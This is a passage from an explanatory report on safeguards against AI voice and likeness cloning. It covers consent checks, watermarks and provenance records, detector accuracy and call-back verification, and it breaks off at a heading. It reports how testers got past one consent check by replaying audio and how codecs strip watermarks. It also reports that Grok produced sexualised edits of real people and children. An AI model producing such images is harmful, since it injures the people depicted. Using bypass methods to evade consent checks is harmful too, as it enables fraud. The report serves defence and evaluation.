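Checking the finished output catches some things that the other filters miss, such as a well-known face that the model produced when nobody asked for it by name. OpenAI's video service Sora, for example, checked several frames of each video and a transcript of the sound. But a transcript contains only the words, so it can't show whose voice the model imitated. Recognising a face still requires a reference picture. And nobody can tell from the video alone whether the person in it agreed to appear, since it can look the same either way.

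Public evidence on how well these filters work is scarce. Huo (2024) reported in *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* that popular voice tools let users imitate political leaders. ElevenLabs has a list of "no-go voices" that users may not clone. In an April letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company how many attempts to clone these voices it had detected, how many it had stopped in progress and how many had succeeded. Companies rarely publish these numbers, which are needed to judge how well a protected list works.

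### The Consumer Reports test

The best-known independent test of consent checks is Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025). Researchers tried to clone a voice with products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. They used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

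ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Resemble AI required a recording made on the spot, but NBC Miami reported that the researchers got round this by playing the old audio from a computer. Descript made the speaker read out a consent statement, which the broadcaster called hard to fake except by cloning the voice at another service. That exception matters because four competitors ask only for a tick or similar declaration. A custom clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four.

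Most of the companies would also have struggled to trace an abuser afterwards. Claburn found that Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify opened an account for anyone who gave a name and an email address. Consumer Reports regarded checking for consent and knowing something about who the customer is as the bare minimum.

The companies' written terms were much stricter than their products. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* had already reported this in 2024. Lovo's terms required written consent from every identifiable person whose voice a customer used, but customers only had to confirm in the software that they had the rights. Relying on such terms lets a deployer blame the customer after the harm but does very little to prevent it.

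Consumer Reports doesn't appear to have repeated the test, so some of these results may be out of date. The test was also fairly small, since it tried one kind of misuse and did not measure how often a determined impostor would succeed. It did show that a person could get past the barrier at most of the products by making a false statement, which takes a second.

### Rules at four services

The table compares two voice services with two video services. HeyGen makes videos of people talking, and its entry is based on *HeyGen Voice* (2026), the company's paper on its cloning system. The table includes Sora, which closed in April 2026, because OpenAI described its rules in more detail than most companies do.

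| Service | Whose likeness it allows | Evidence it asks for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientDesk AI (voice) | Anyone who consents | Professional clone: a live reading that matches the uploads. Instant clone: the user's statement | No live check on instant clones |
| ElevenLabs (voice) | Professional clone: the user's own voice. Instant clone: others too, except "no-go voices" | Professional clone: a text read within 10 seconds. Instant clone: a ticked box, when Consumer Reports tested it | Instant clones, unless the check has changed |
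| HeyGen (video and voice) | Anyone who consents | "Verified consent" from the person, who can have the voice removed at any time | The paper gives no method or error rates |
| OpenAI's Sora (video, closed) | People who enrolled themselves and, from March 2026, people in uploaded photos | A recording of face and voice for enrolment, and the user's statement for photos | Photos, and people who had died |

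Both voice companies apply a strong consent check to professional clones and a weak one to instant clones. PatientDesk's reason is that a professional clone reproduces a voice closely, and it does score higher on similarity, at about 0.77 against 0.65 for an instant clone. That difference probably matters for an audiobook. But a fraudster who plays ten seconds of sobbing to a frightened parent doesn't need the closer match, so the product that suits him best has the weaker check. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to add live checks for instant clones.

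### How Sora's rules changed

When OpenAI released the Sora app in September 2025, it set strict rules for depicting living people. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves from several angles and spoke aloud (WYSU, 2025). OpenAI called the resulting likeness a cameo, and later a character. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users decided who could use their likeness, could withdraw permission at any time and could see every video that included it, even other people's drafts. OpenAI also restricted uploads of pictures showing lifelike people, and all video uploads, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. Letting people see drafts was a particularly good idea, because they could object before anyone else saw the video.

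OpenAI also tried to block videos of public figures who had not enrolled, but the actor Bryan Cranston found his face and voice in Sora videos. OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its filters after talks with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. The company kept its opt-in rule and promised to deal with complaints quickly. The fault was in the filter rather than the policy, and such failures are hard to rule out because the model has presumably learned from pictures of famous people.

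For dead people, the problem was the policy itself, because they could neither enrol nor refuse. Users made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and many others. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reports that OpenAI temporarily blocked Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness after what the company called "disrespectful depictions" of him. Talent agencies also objected. MPR News (2025) reported that United Talent Agency called the use of its clients' likenesses without consent or payment "exploitation, not innovation".

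These complaints led OpenAI to tighten some controls, but in March 2026 it also loosened an important one. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced that users could now make videos from photographs of family and friends after stating that everyone shown had agreed. Consumer Reports had criticised this kind of declaration a year earlier. OpenAI paired this change with other protections, including stricter filters than for enrolled characters, tighter limits on pictures of children and a watermark on every shared video. Enrolled users could also choose a setting that limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance.

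The relaxation has a sensible motive, because recording herself from several angles is a lot to ask of a grandmother for a birthday video. But the people most likely to misuse a photograph of an acquaintance are also willing to tick a box, so nearly all the protection had to come from the filters. There was little time to find out whether they were good enough, because the app closed on April 26, 2026, about five weeks after the relaxation. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the date when other companies' software loses access.

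The same questions now apply to OpenAI's still images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a model that keeps more of an original picture's details when it edits. This is useful for editing family photographs, but it also makes a fake based on someone's photograph more convincing. OpenAI based the model's protections on those of the previous version and added some new ones.

### What Grok lacked

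Grok had few of these controls when users began using it to undress people in photographs in late December 2025. Its editing feature needed only a photograph and a plain text command, according to The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children*, and users did not have to show that the person pictured had agreed. OpenAI had restricted uploads showing lifelike people three months earlier, so xAI had a recent example to follow.

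A check on the finished picture should have caught much of the rest. It is hard to tell whether a person consented, but a classifier can recognise a bikini or a child's face reasonably well, and xAI could have held back doubtful pictures until someone had reviewed them. Instead, Grok replied in public, so the person shown could not check the picture first and often learned of it only once others could see it. xAI acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and said it was fixing them urgently.

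xAI's first limit was the paywall. A payment may help to identify an abuser, but it has nothing to do with the consent of the person in the photograph. Only on January 14, 16 days after the feature appeared, did the company say it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and that this applied to subscribers too, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* adds that xAI also promised to block some image generation by location, depending on local law. This leaves a woman's protection dependent on where the user happens to be.

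The restrictions had some effect. In AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), around half of a sample of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing, and by January 13 and 14 the share had fallen below 10%. Most of that fall probably came before the January 14 announcement, so the paywall or unannounced changes may explain more of it than the announced restrictions do. Abuse continued on X, and users who were refused there could turn to Grok's own website and app, which still produced far more explicit pictures than the X account did.

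The January rule is also narrow. It restricts revealing clothes regardless of consent, so it prevents a swimwear designer from editing a picture of herself in swimwear but doesn't stop someone from editing a picture of a neighbour to show them drunk or under arrest.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can avoid all of these checks. PatientDesk keeps the weights of Alania-2 (the learned numbers that make it work) private, but it generated most of the training audio with VoxCPM2, a larger model whose weights anyone can download. After PatientDesk trained VoxCPM2 further on its own data, that model copied voices from English recordings into Turkish better than Alania-2 did, with a similarity of 0.64 against 0.41. Withholding Alania-2 therefore does little to stop a capable impostor. Voice cloning also requires less and less skill. Hassan's letter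 quotes the security firm NCC Group, which found real-time voice cloning "accessible to those with even limited technical and financial means".

The record of actual abuse suggests that checks at commercial services are useful, even if they annoy honest customers. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* notes that ElevenLabs was implicated in the robocall that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024, so even someone planning a well-publicised political fake seems to have found a commercial product easiest to use. People could also download image generators long before December 2025, yet sexual fakes spread extremely fast on X once Grok would make one in reply to a single message. This suggests that many of those users would not have bothered to install a generator.

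## Marking generated media so that it can be traced

If an impersonator gets past a consent check, the deployer can still leave evidence of the file's origin. It can attach a signed record to the file, hide a signal in the sound or picture, add a visible label, or keep a log of everything it generates.

### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states how the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The standard's basic unit is the manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

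Suppose a news photographer uses a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a hash, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the picture. It puts the hash in a manifest with details such as the date, and signs the manifest with a secret key. When an editor crops the picture, the editing program adds a second manifest that records the crop and refers to the first. A reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. An image generator can sign its output in the same way, with a statement that AI made it.

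If everything matches, the reader knows that a trusted signer made these statements and that nobody has since changed the protected parts of the file. The picture may still be misleading, because a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene. C2PA itself explains that its credentials don't show whether the provenance data is true.

Even the narrower assurance has gaps. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could replace a file's timestamp without detection. They also changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which leaves the location unsigned for privacy, and a checking tool displayed the false one. A photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's tool still showed the signature as valid, while another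 tool showed it as invalid. Credentials can also expire. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. C2PA's flaws matter less to a deployer labelling its own output, since few people want to forge a label marking a picture as artificial, though someone trying to discredit a genuine video might.

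### How a watermark works

A watermark is a signal in the content itself that software can detect and people don't notice. One method uses the many small choices a generator makes, such as the next word of a text or the next unit of sound in speech, where several candidates would often do equally well. At each step, a secret key splits the candidates into two halves, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key, and the generator slightly favours one half. A detector with the same key repeats the splits and counts how often the choice fell in the favoured half.

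In an unmarked file, about half the choices will match by chance. If m of n choices match, the distance from chance in standard deviations is

z = (m − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Across 200 choices, an unmarked file would average 100 matches by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130 matches, z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. An unmarked file would reach at least 130 matches about once in 75,000 times.

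Whether that is rare enough depends on how many files the detector checks. A platform that checks 75 million unmarked recordings would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. If it accepted a false positive rate of 1%, 117 matches would be enough, but the platform would wrongly flag 750,000 recordings.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short clips. With 50 choices and the same 65% match rate, z is only 2.1, too low for the 1% threshold. Damage has a similar effect. If compression scrambles half of the 200 choices, those will match only by chance, so the expected count falls from 130 to 115 and z is again 2.1. A few seconds of sobbing on a bad phone line is both short and damaged, which makes its watermark especially hard to detect.

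Better-designed watermarks can withstand more damage to a recording and still be detected. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) evaluates speech watermarks by the probability that an unmarked recording would look at least as much like a marked one, so a lower probability means stronger evidence of a watermark. For one speech model, the probability was about 0.03 with a baseline watermark, too high to meet the 1% threshold, and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ with the paper's new method.

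Google's SynthID, the most widely used family of watermarks, covers images, video, audio and text (Rijo, *Explaining SynthID*, 2026). Unlike the method above, the image version uses one program to add the watermark to the finished picture and a matching program to look for it, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025). Other companies can therefore use the watermark with their own generators. Google still has to decide what score counts as a detection and when the detector should give no result.

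### Visible labels and generation logs

Most people will never run a detector, so a visible label can reach many more of them, but it is easy to crop out or fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that someone can paste the C2PA icon onto a picture that has no credentials. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that a label shows how an image was made, but not why.

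*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content, but also evidence that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that is unlabelled. A platform that labels half its fakes may therefore make the other half somewhat more believable.

A deployer can keep a generation log that records the time, the account and a fingerprint for each output. The fingerprint is a compact description that should still match after small changes. Because the log stays with the deployer, nobody can strip it from the file. If a victim or the police bring in a suspicious file, the deployer can search the log for a match. Mondaq describes logs and fingerprints as a fallback for content such as text, where neither metadata nor watermarks are reliable. The search only works if someone asks the company whose system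 generated the file.

The log also links a file to the person who requested it. A watermark may show that Google's software made a video without showing who asked for it. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes hiding information about the user in the content, which would help investigators but could expose a satirist to anyone who gained access to the detector. Keeping identities in the log and releasing them only through a legal process seems safer.

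### How marks get lost

Provenance records are easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many platforms discard the record when they process an upload. *Media Integrity and Authentication* suggests pairing the record with a watermark that points to it, so that software can find the record again.

*DuraMark* (2026) presents a watermark for synthetic speech and compares it with older ones. All of them held up well against MP3 and Opus compression, added noise and the removal of high frequencies. The older ones did much worse against neural codecs, which turn speech into a small set of learned codes and then generate new speech from them. WavMark failed most of these tests, and AudioSeal and Timbre did well in some but dropped sharply in others. DuraMark's detection rate stayed above 95%.

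Neural codecs are so destructive to watermarks because they rebuild the sound instead of copying it. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that weak traces can disappear in the process. Watermarks are made weak so that listeners won't hear them. These codecs are becoming common in ordinary speech software, so an impostor may remove a watermark without trying.

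The tests disagree about noise-removal software. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) reports that existing watermarks also fail under it, while the older methods in the DuraMark tests survived two such programs. *NeuMark* (2026) found that every method it compared had difficulty with changes of speed. There has been some progress on codecs. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) found that training a watermark against two codecs also made it more robust against codecs not used in training. But the inventors chose the attacks in most of these tests, so the 95% figure is probably optimistic for a determined opponent.

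Someone listening to a telephone call has no file to upload to a watermark detector. When Deborah Del Mastro heard what sounded like her kidnapped daughter, the telephone company or an app on her phone would have had to run the detector during the call. The results for compression and filtering suggest that a good watermark could survive a traditional telephone line, which carries only a narrow band of frequencies.

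### Which services mark output, and which platforms show it

Google's SynthID watermark has spread beyond its own products. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners. Google says that more than 180 billion pieces of content carry the watermark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). Meta has been working on identifying and labelling AI content on its platforms since February 2024, and has released a trial tool for detecting images made with its own AI (Reinisch, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, 2026).

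On October 7, 2026, Google opened a SynthID detector to the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that it covered four companies at launch, and Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Apple's models would follow soon. Google bars bulk queries, which is inconvenient for researchers but makes it harder for an attacker to alter a fake repeatedly until the detector no longer finds the mark.

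If such a detector finds no mark in a clip, that is only weak evidence that the clip is genuine. Suppose half of all fakes start with a mark and 60% of those marks survive. Then 70% of fakes will have no detectable mark, and neither will nearly all genuine recordings. Someone who thought a clip had a 50% chance of being fake should still put the chance at about 41% after the detector finds nothing. Finding a mark is much stronger evidence that a clip is fake, provided the false positive rate is low.

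Social media platforms could check for marks automatically, but they do so unevenly. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded content from ten popular AI tools, all of it carrying standard marks, to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads and commonly stripped the marks afterwards. In another 2026 test, Indicator used content from Google, Meta and OpenAI. YouTube labelled roughly half, TikTok about a third and Instagram only 14%, even though Instagram's owner, Meta, had made some of the content.

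The results were worse for posts already in circulation. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts on subjects such as elections and public health, and experts examined 500 of them. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that the experts identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. If the platforms found deepfakes only through marks and caught 61% of the marked ones, a little over half of the deepfakes must have been marked when posted. This rough inference suggests that detecting existing marks more reliably would help but still leave many deepfakes unlabelled.

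### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now makes marking compulsory for most generators offered in Europe. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that supplies an AI system, which includes most companies that offer one to the public. A "deployer", listed in the table as a professional user, is an organisation or professional who uses the system, such as an advertising agency.

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
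|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system placed on the market on or after August 2, 2026 | Mark output and make it detectable | August 2, 2026 |
| Provider of an older system | The same | December 2, 2026 |
| Professional user | Visibly disclose deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |

The later date comes from an amendment that gave existing systems four more months (Council of the European Union, 2026). That period has now ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

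Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), marking and detection must together be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as is technically feasible. A mark that only its maker can detect is therefore not enough. Realistic speech in a specific person's voice needs a mark, but a custom voice that only helps a disabled person to communicate does not. Live content that nobody records can be exempt if marking isn't feasible and the audience knows that AI is involved, so a secret face swap on a business call would not qualify.

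A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives companies a recognised way to comply. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that signatories combine signed metadata with a watermark because no single technique is good enough. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, adds that signatories must offer a free detector, keep existing marks where feasible, and make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027; logging is optional.

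According to the European Commission (2026), 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by November 18. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. Of the six voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested, only Resemble AI is listed under its own name. The others may still mark their output, as ElevenLabs' partnership with Google suggests, and the law binds them whether or not they sign.

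### People who avoid marks

The main objection to marking is that people who mean harm will use tools that leave no mark. A fraudster can run a downloaded model on his own computer, and if watermarking is a separate step, he can remove that step. The law does little about this. Open-source systems must comply with Article 50, but the Commission only encourages those who publish a model or other component on its own to build in marking. People who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons also have no duty to disclose them.

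This is a good argument against treating unmarked files as genuine, but a weaker one against marking. Many abusers use whatever tool is easiest, as the fake Biden robocall and the many abusive images made with Grok showed. In those cases, a mark can identify the service, and the service's log can identify the account. Investigators may still be unable to identify the person if the service never checked who opened the account.

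Marks can also help verify genuine recordings. The objection is weaker here because the person making the recording wants the mark to survive. Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA built in, the M11-P, in October 2023. A news agency could sign its footage, and a company could sign its chief executive's video messages so that employees can check them. But requiring signatures from everyone would be a mistake, because someone who films a crime on an old phone will have no credentials to show, even if the footage is real.

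## Recognising an impersonation and confirming identity

Many fakes reach people without any mark that software could detect. Someone who hears a fake voice on the telephone has little time to look for a mark, and often has to decide within minutes whether to believe the caller.

### How well people recognise a cloned voice

A voice clone can deceive listeners by sounding human or by sounding like a particular person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested the two separately. The study used ElevenLabs' instant cloning to copy 220 speakers. In one experiment, 304 listeners, who weren't told that some voices were artificial, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. They seldom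 confused two real people with similar voices (a median of 11%). In the other experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips, half of them clones, and judged whether each was real. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%.

The 80% figure matters more for fraud. A mother who picks up the phone is wondering whether the caller is her daughter, and she may not consider that the voice could be a machine's.

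Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave 50 listeners a harder test, making each clone from about four minutes of speech and cleaning up the real and cloned clips alike. Listeners judged 58% of the cloned voices and 62% of the real ones to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 50 listeners did much better with generic AI voices that didn't copy a particular person, judging 41% of them to be human, compared with 81% of the real voices.

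In both studies, the listeners did not know the speakers. Knowing a voice well might help a parent notice a fake, but it could also make her easier to fool. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people tend to be less guarded when a voice resembles one they know.

Many other experiments found accuracy between 60% and 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Several studies published in 2026 report lower figures, but they need careful reading. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that 172 people aged 18 to 30 judged 54.0% of voices correctly, and that listeners' confidence did not predict whether they were right. But the study reused clips that Lavan's team had made in 2024, with the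 breaths removed. People who said they listened for breathing still did slightly better. Ivory and colleagues tested eight such cues, so one could easily have looked useful by chance.

The figure was even lower in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), where 47 listeners marked the parts of a recording that sounded artificial. They marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech. This is the share of the speech they marked, not the share of fake clips they noticed. When the researchers combined everyone's marks, all five fully synthetic clips were classed as partly synthetic, so some listeners had noticed something wrong but underestimated how much of the clip was fake.

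*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of scam calls, which is closer to real life. Its 22 participants were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most participants took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. However, the AI voices were ready-made rather than cloned, and the human speakers read from a script with every "uh" written in, which may have made them sound artificial.

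All these experiments seem to have used voice systems from 2025 or earlier, so the newest clones are probably harder to recognise. Brief training doesn't seem to solve this. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of recordings labelled as human or AI. Afterwards, the listeners' brain activity differed more between the two kinds of voice, but they were barely better at telling them apart.

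### Faces and video

Knowing a face well does little to help people spot an AI-generated picture of it. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed 115 people a mix of real photographs of celebrities and pictures of them made with ChatGPT. Participants correctly judged whether a picture was real 52% of the time. Those who knew a celebrity's face well were better at recognising real photographs as real, but slightly worse at spotting fakes.

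Providing real photographs for comparison helped more. When the researchers put two photographs labelled as real beside each picture, the estimated share of fakes that people caught rose from 32% to 56%, but the share of real pictures they accepted fell from 70% to 62%. A reviewer who handles complaints about fake profiles should therefore have genuine photographs to compare, though they will still make many mistakes.

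In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that people with exceptional face recognition were better than ordinary viewers at spotting synthetic faces. A platform might want such people to review images, but they may not be better at judging voices, since Ivory and colleagues found no significant link between skill with faces and skill with voices.

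For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 video clips of a person speaking in public, using seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, including Google's Veo 3.1. Each clip lasted five seconds and had no sound. Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two earlier collections of deepfakes. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips.

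The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", goes a bit far, because viewers called 52.6% of the fakes fake but only 24.0% of the real clips. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but not nearly reliably enough to decide whether to send money. Viewers did somewhat worse in *SynthForensics* (2026), where 118 people saw synthetic videos beside real footage and flagged 40.2% of the synthetic ones.

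### How detectors learn, and why they miss new fakes

The developer of an automatic detector trains it on labelled examples of real recordings and fakes from known generators, adjusting the model until it gives the fakes high scores and the real recordings low ones. Whoever runs the detector then chooses a threshold, and the detector flags any recording that scores above it.

*AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests how well such training carries over. Entrants trained their detectors on about 10,000 real clips and 40,000 fakes from 20 generators. The test used fakes from 27 other sources and real speech from sources such as phones, cars and smart glasses. The organisers also added noise and compression, and included fakes played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. Their own best detector scored 76.73% on Macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed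 fakes and false alarms, and the winning entry scored 90.71%. Even the top five entries' errors clustered on particular generators and on the replayed speech.

Detectors work less well on fakes from new generators because these leave different traces from the old ones. Training also rewards a detector for using any difference between the real and fake examples, even one unrelated to forgery. If the real clips contain room echo and the fakes don't, a detector can do well by measuring echo, but it will then accept a fake as real if someone re-recorded it in a room with echo. *ICLAD* (2026) reports that detectors do very well on fakes of scripted studio speech and much worse on realistic ones. A telephone line can also destroy the traces that a detector needs.

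*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the drop on files that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024: 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. It used the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Compared with the older tests, the average AUC of freely available detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The table adds two detectors from the DF26 study.

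| Detector | AUC on an older test | AUC on a newer test | Who ran the newer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | Chandra and colleagues |
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | Chandra and colleagues |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | Chandra and colleagues |
| DFD-FCG (video) | 0.94 | 0.50 | Shykula and colleagues |
| GenD-PE (video) | 0.90 | 0.70 | Shykula and colleagues |

Every detector in the DF26 study (the last two rows) was trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, but the test videos were entirely synthetic. The result shows that old training data prepares detectors poorly for new video, but a detector trained in 2026 might do much better. Chandra and colleagues saw the same effect when they retrained the audio detectors on part of their own collection, after which the best one reached 86% accuracy.

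Commercial detectors did better than the free ones, with top accuracies of 89% for audio, 82% for images and 78% for video in December 2024. The audio figure is probably too high. When the researchers couldn't trace a clip's source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the detectors influenced the labels used to score them. The best image detector was nearly always right when it flagged an image as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

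Someone buying a detector should therefore be wary of a single good score. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports that one detector had an error rate of 0.03% on one collection of speech and 31.94% on another. On ASVspoof 2019, an old benchmark for fake speech, six detectors in *DetectZoo* (2026) all had an AUC above 0.978, so a high score there hardly helps a buyer tell a good product from a mediocre one. A more useful test would use recordings from the buyer's own telephone lines and clones from generators released after the detector was trained. It should also include deliberately degraded files, since *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple reductions in quality defeated most free detectors.

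### When most alarms are false

When fakes are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a telephone company screens 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. Its detector catches 95% of clones and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 cloned calls, but also 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 genuine calls. Of the 10,094 alarms, only 95, or 0.94%, are correct.

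In general, if p is the share of calls that are cloned, d the share of clones that the detector catches and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Catching the last five clones would barely change the result, because almost all the alarms come from genuine calls. To make half the alarms correct, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to just under 0.01%. If noisy lines raised that rate to 10%, only about one alarm in 1,050 would be correct.

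People would do far worse than this detector. If customers judged voices as Barrington's listeners did, they would suspect about 326,000 genuine callers and catch 61 of the clones. In practice, they wouldn't expect half of all callers to be fake, so they would suspect far fewer people but also miss more clones.

The detector is still useful if an alarm leads only to a quick check. Blocking 9,999 genuine calls would be absurd. If a bank instead spent two minutes on each alarm, ringing the customer back, the work would take about 336 hours, or three and a half hours for every clone caught. That is a reasonable amount of work to prevent someone from losing their savings.

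A bank can also raise p by screening only the risky calls. Suppose 10,000 of the million callers, including 80 of the 100 clones, ask to send a large sum to a new account. The detector flags 76 clones and about 99 genuine callers, so 43% of the alarms are correct. If a journalist has a suspicious file with a 50% chance of being fake, an alarm from the same detector would be correct 99% of the time, as long as its error rates were the same for that kind of file.

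A detector of synthetic speech also doesn't identify the caller. It will pass a human mimic, and Chandra and colleagues admit that they couldn't tell a highly skilled impressionist from AI by ear. The detector may flag a genuine customer who has lost her voice and speaks through a synthetic copy of it, and a bank that treats every alarm as fraud will then lock her out of her account.

### Checks that work even on a perfect fake

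Someone who may be talking to an impostor should end the call and ring the real person on a number they already had. Even a perfect copy of a voice doesn't let an impostor control who answers that number, and the recipient doesn't need to decide whether the first call sounded odd. The number has to come from the recipient's own contacts or the company's records, because an impostor will readily supply one that leads to an accomplice. The method fails if the real person doesn't pick up or a thief has taken over their number, so it helps to have another person to try.

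A code word lets a family check a caller without hanging up. Hyun recommends one that only the people concerned know. It shouldn't be a pet's name or anything else that appears on social media, and the family should change it after using it on a call that might have been fake. A frightened teenager may well forget the word, so a wrong answer is a reason to ring back rather than proof of fraud. Arshad cites a Gallup survey that found no difference by age in how often people fall for scams, so agreeing a word only with the grandparents would be a mistake.

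Companies can require a second approver for payments, but the two people need separate evidence. At Arup, the employee saw several apparent colleagues on the video call, all of them fake, and a second employee in the same meeting would probably have been fooled too. In the scheme that prosecutors described in November 2026, the impostors supplied fake lawyers to reassure the victim. The company should therefore choose the approver in advance, and the approver should confirm the request directly with the executive, using the company's own directory. The rule also has to apply to the total going to a new payee, because a fraudster can split the sum to stay under a limit on single payments.

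A delay before the first payment to a new payee gives people time to talk to someone else, but it does little if nobody uses that time. At Arup, where the fraud went unnoticed for about a week, holding the money for 24 hours might have changed nothing. Requiring someone to ring the supposed recipient or the executive during the delay would have been a much stronger safeguard.

Finally, banks and other services should stop accepting a voice as a password. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) gives the example of a bank that authorises transfers by a voice call. Software that checks a caller's voice works much like PatientDesk AI's consent check, which a good voice clone could probably pass. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) also argues that voices aren't unique imprints. A bank can instead ask the customer to approve the transfer in its app, or ring the number on her account. It could still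 ask extra questions if the voice is a poor match.

In two of the best-known frauds, the one at Arup and the fake kidnapping, asking the real person or office exposed the lie immediately, but only after the money had gone. These cases show that a direct call works when someone makes it, but not how many people would make it under pressure. A company can test its own staff by sending them mock payment requests and counting how many call to check.

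A company can also work out how rarely the checks need to prevent a loss to cover their cost. If it pays 2,000 new payees a year and spends ten minutes confirming each one, at $60 an hour, the checks would cost $20,000 a year. The smallest loss that prosecutors itemised in the November case was $2.7 million, so the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss in 135 years.

### The fake kidnapping, step by step

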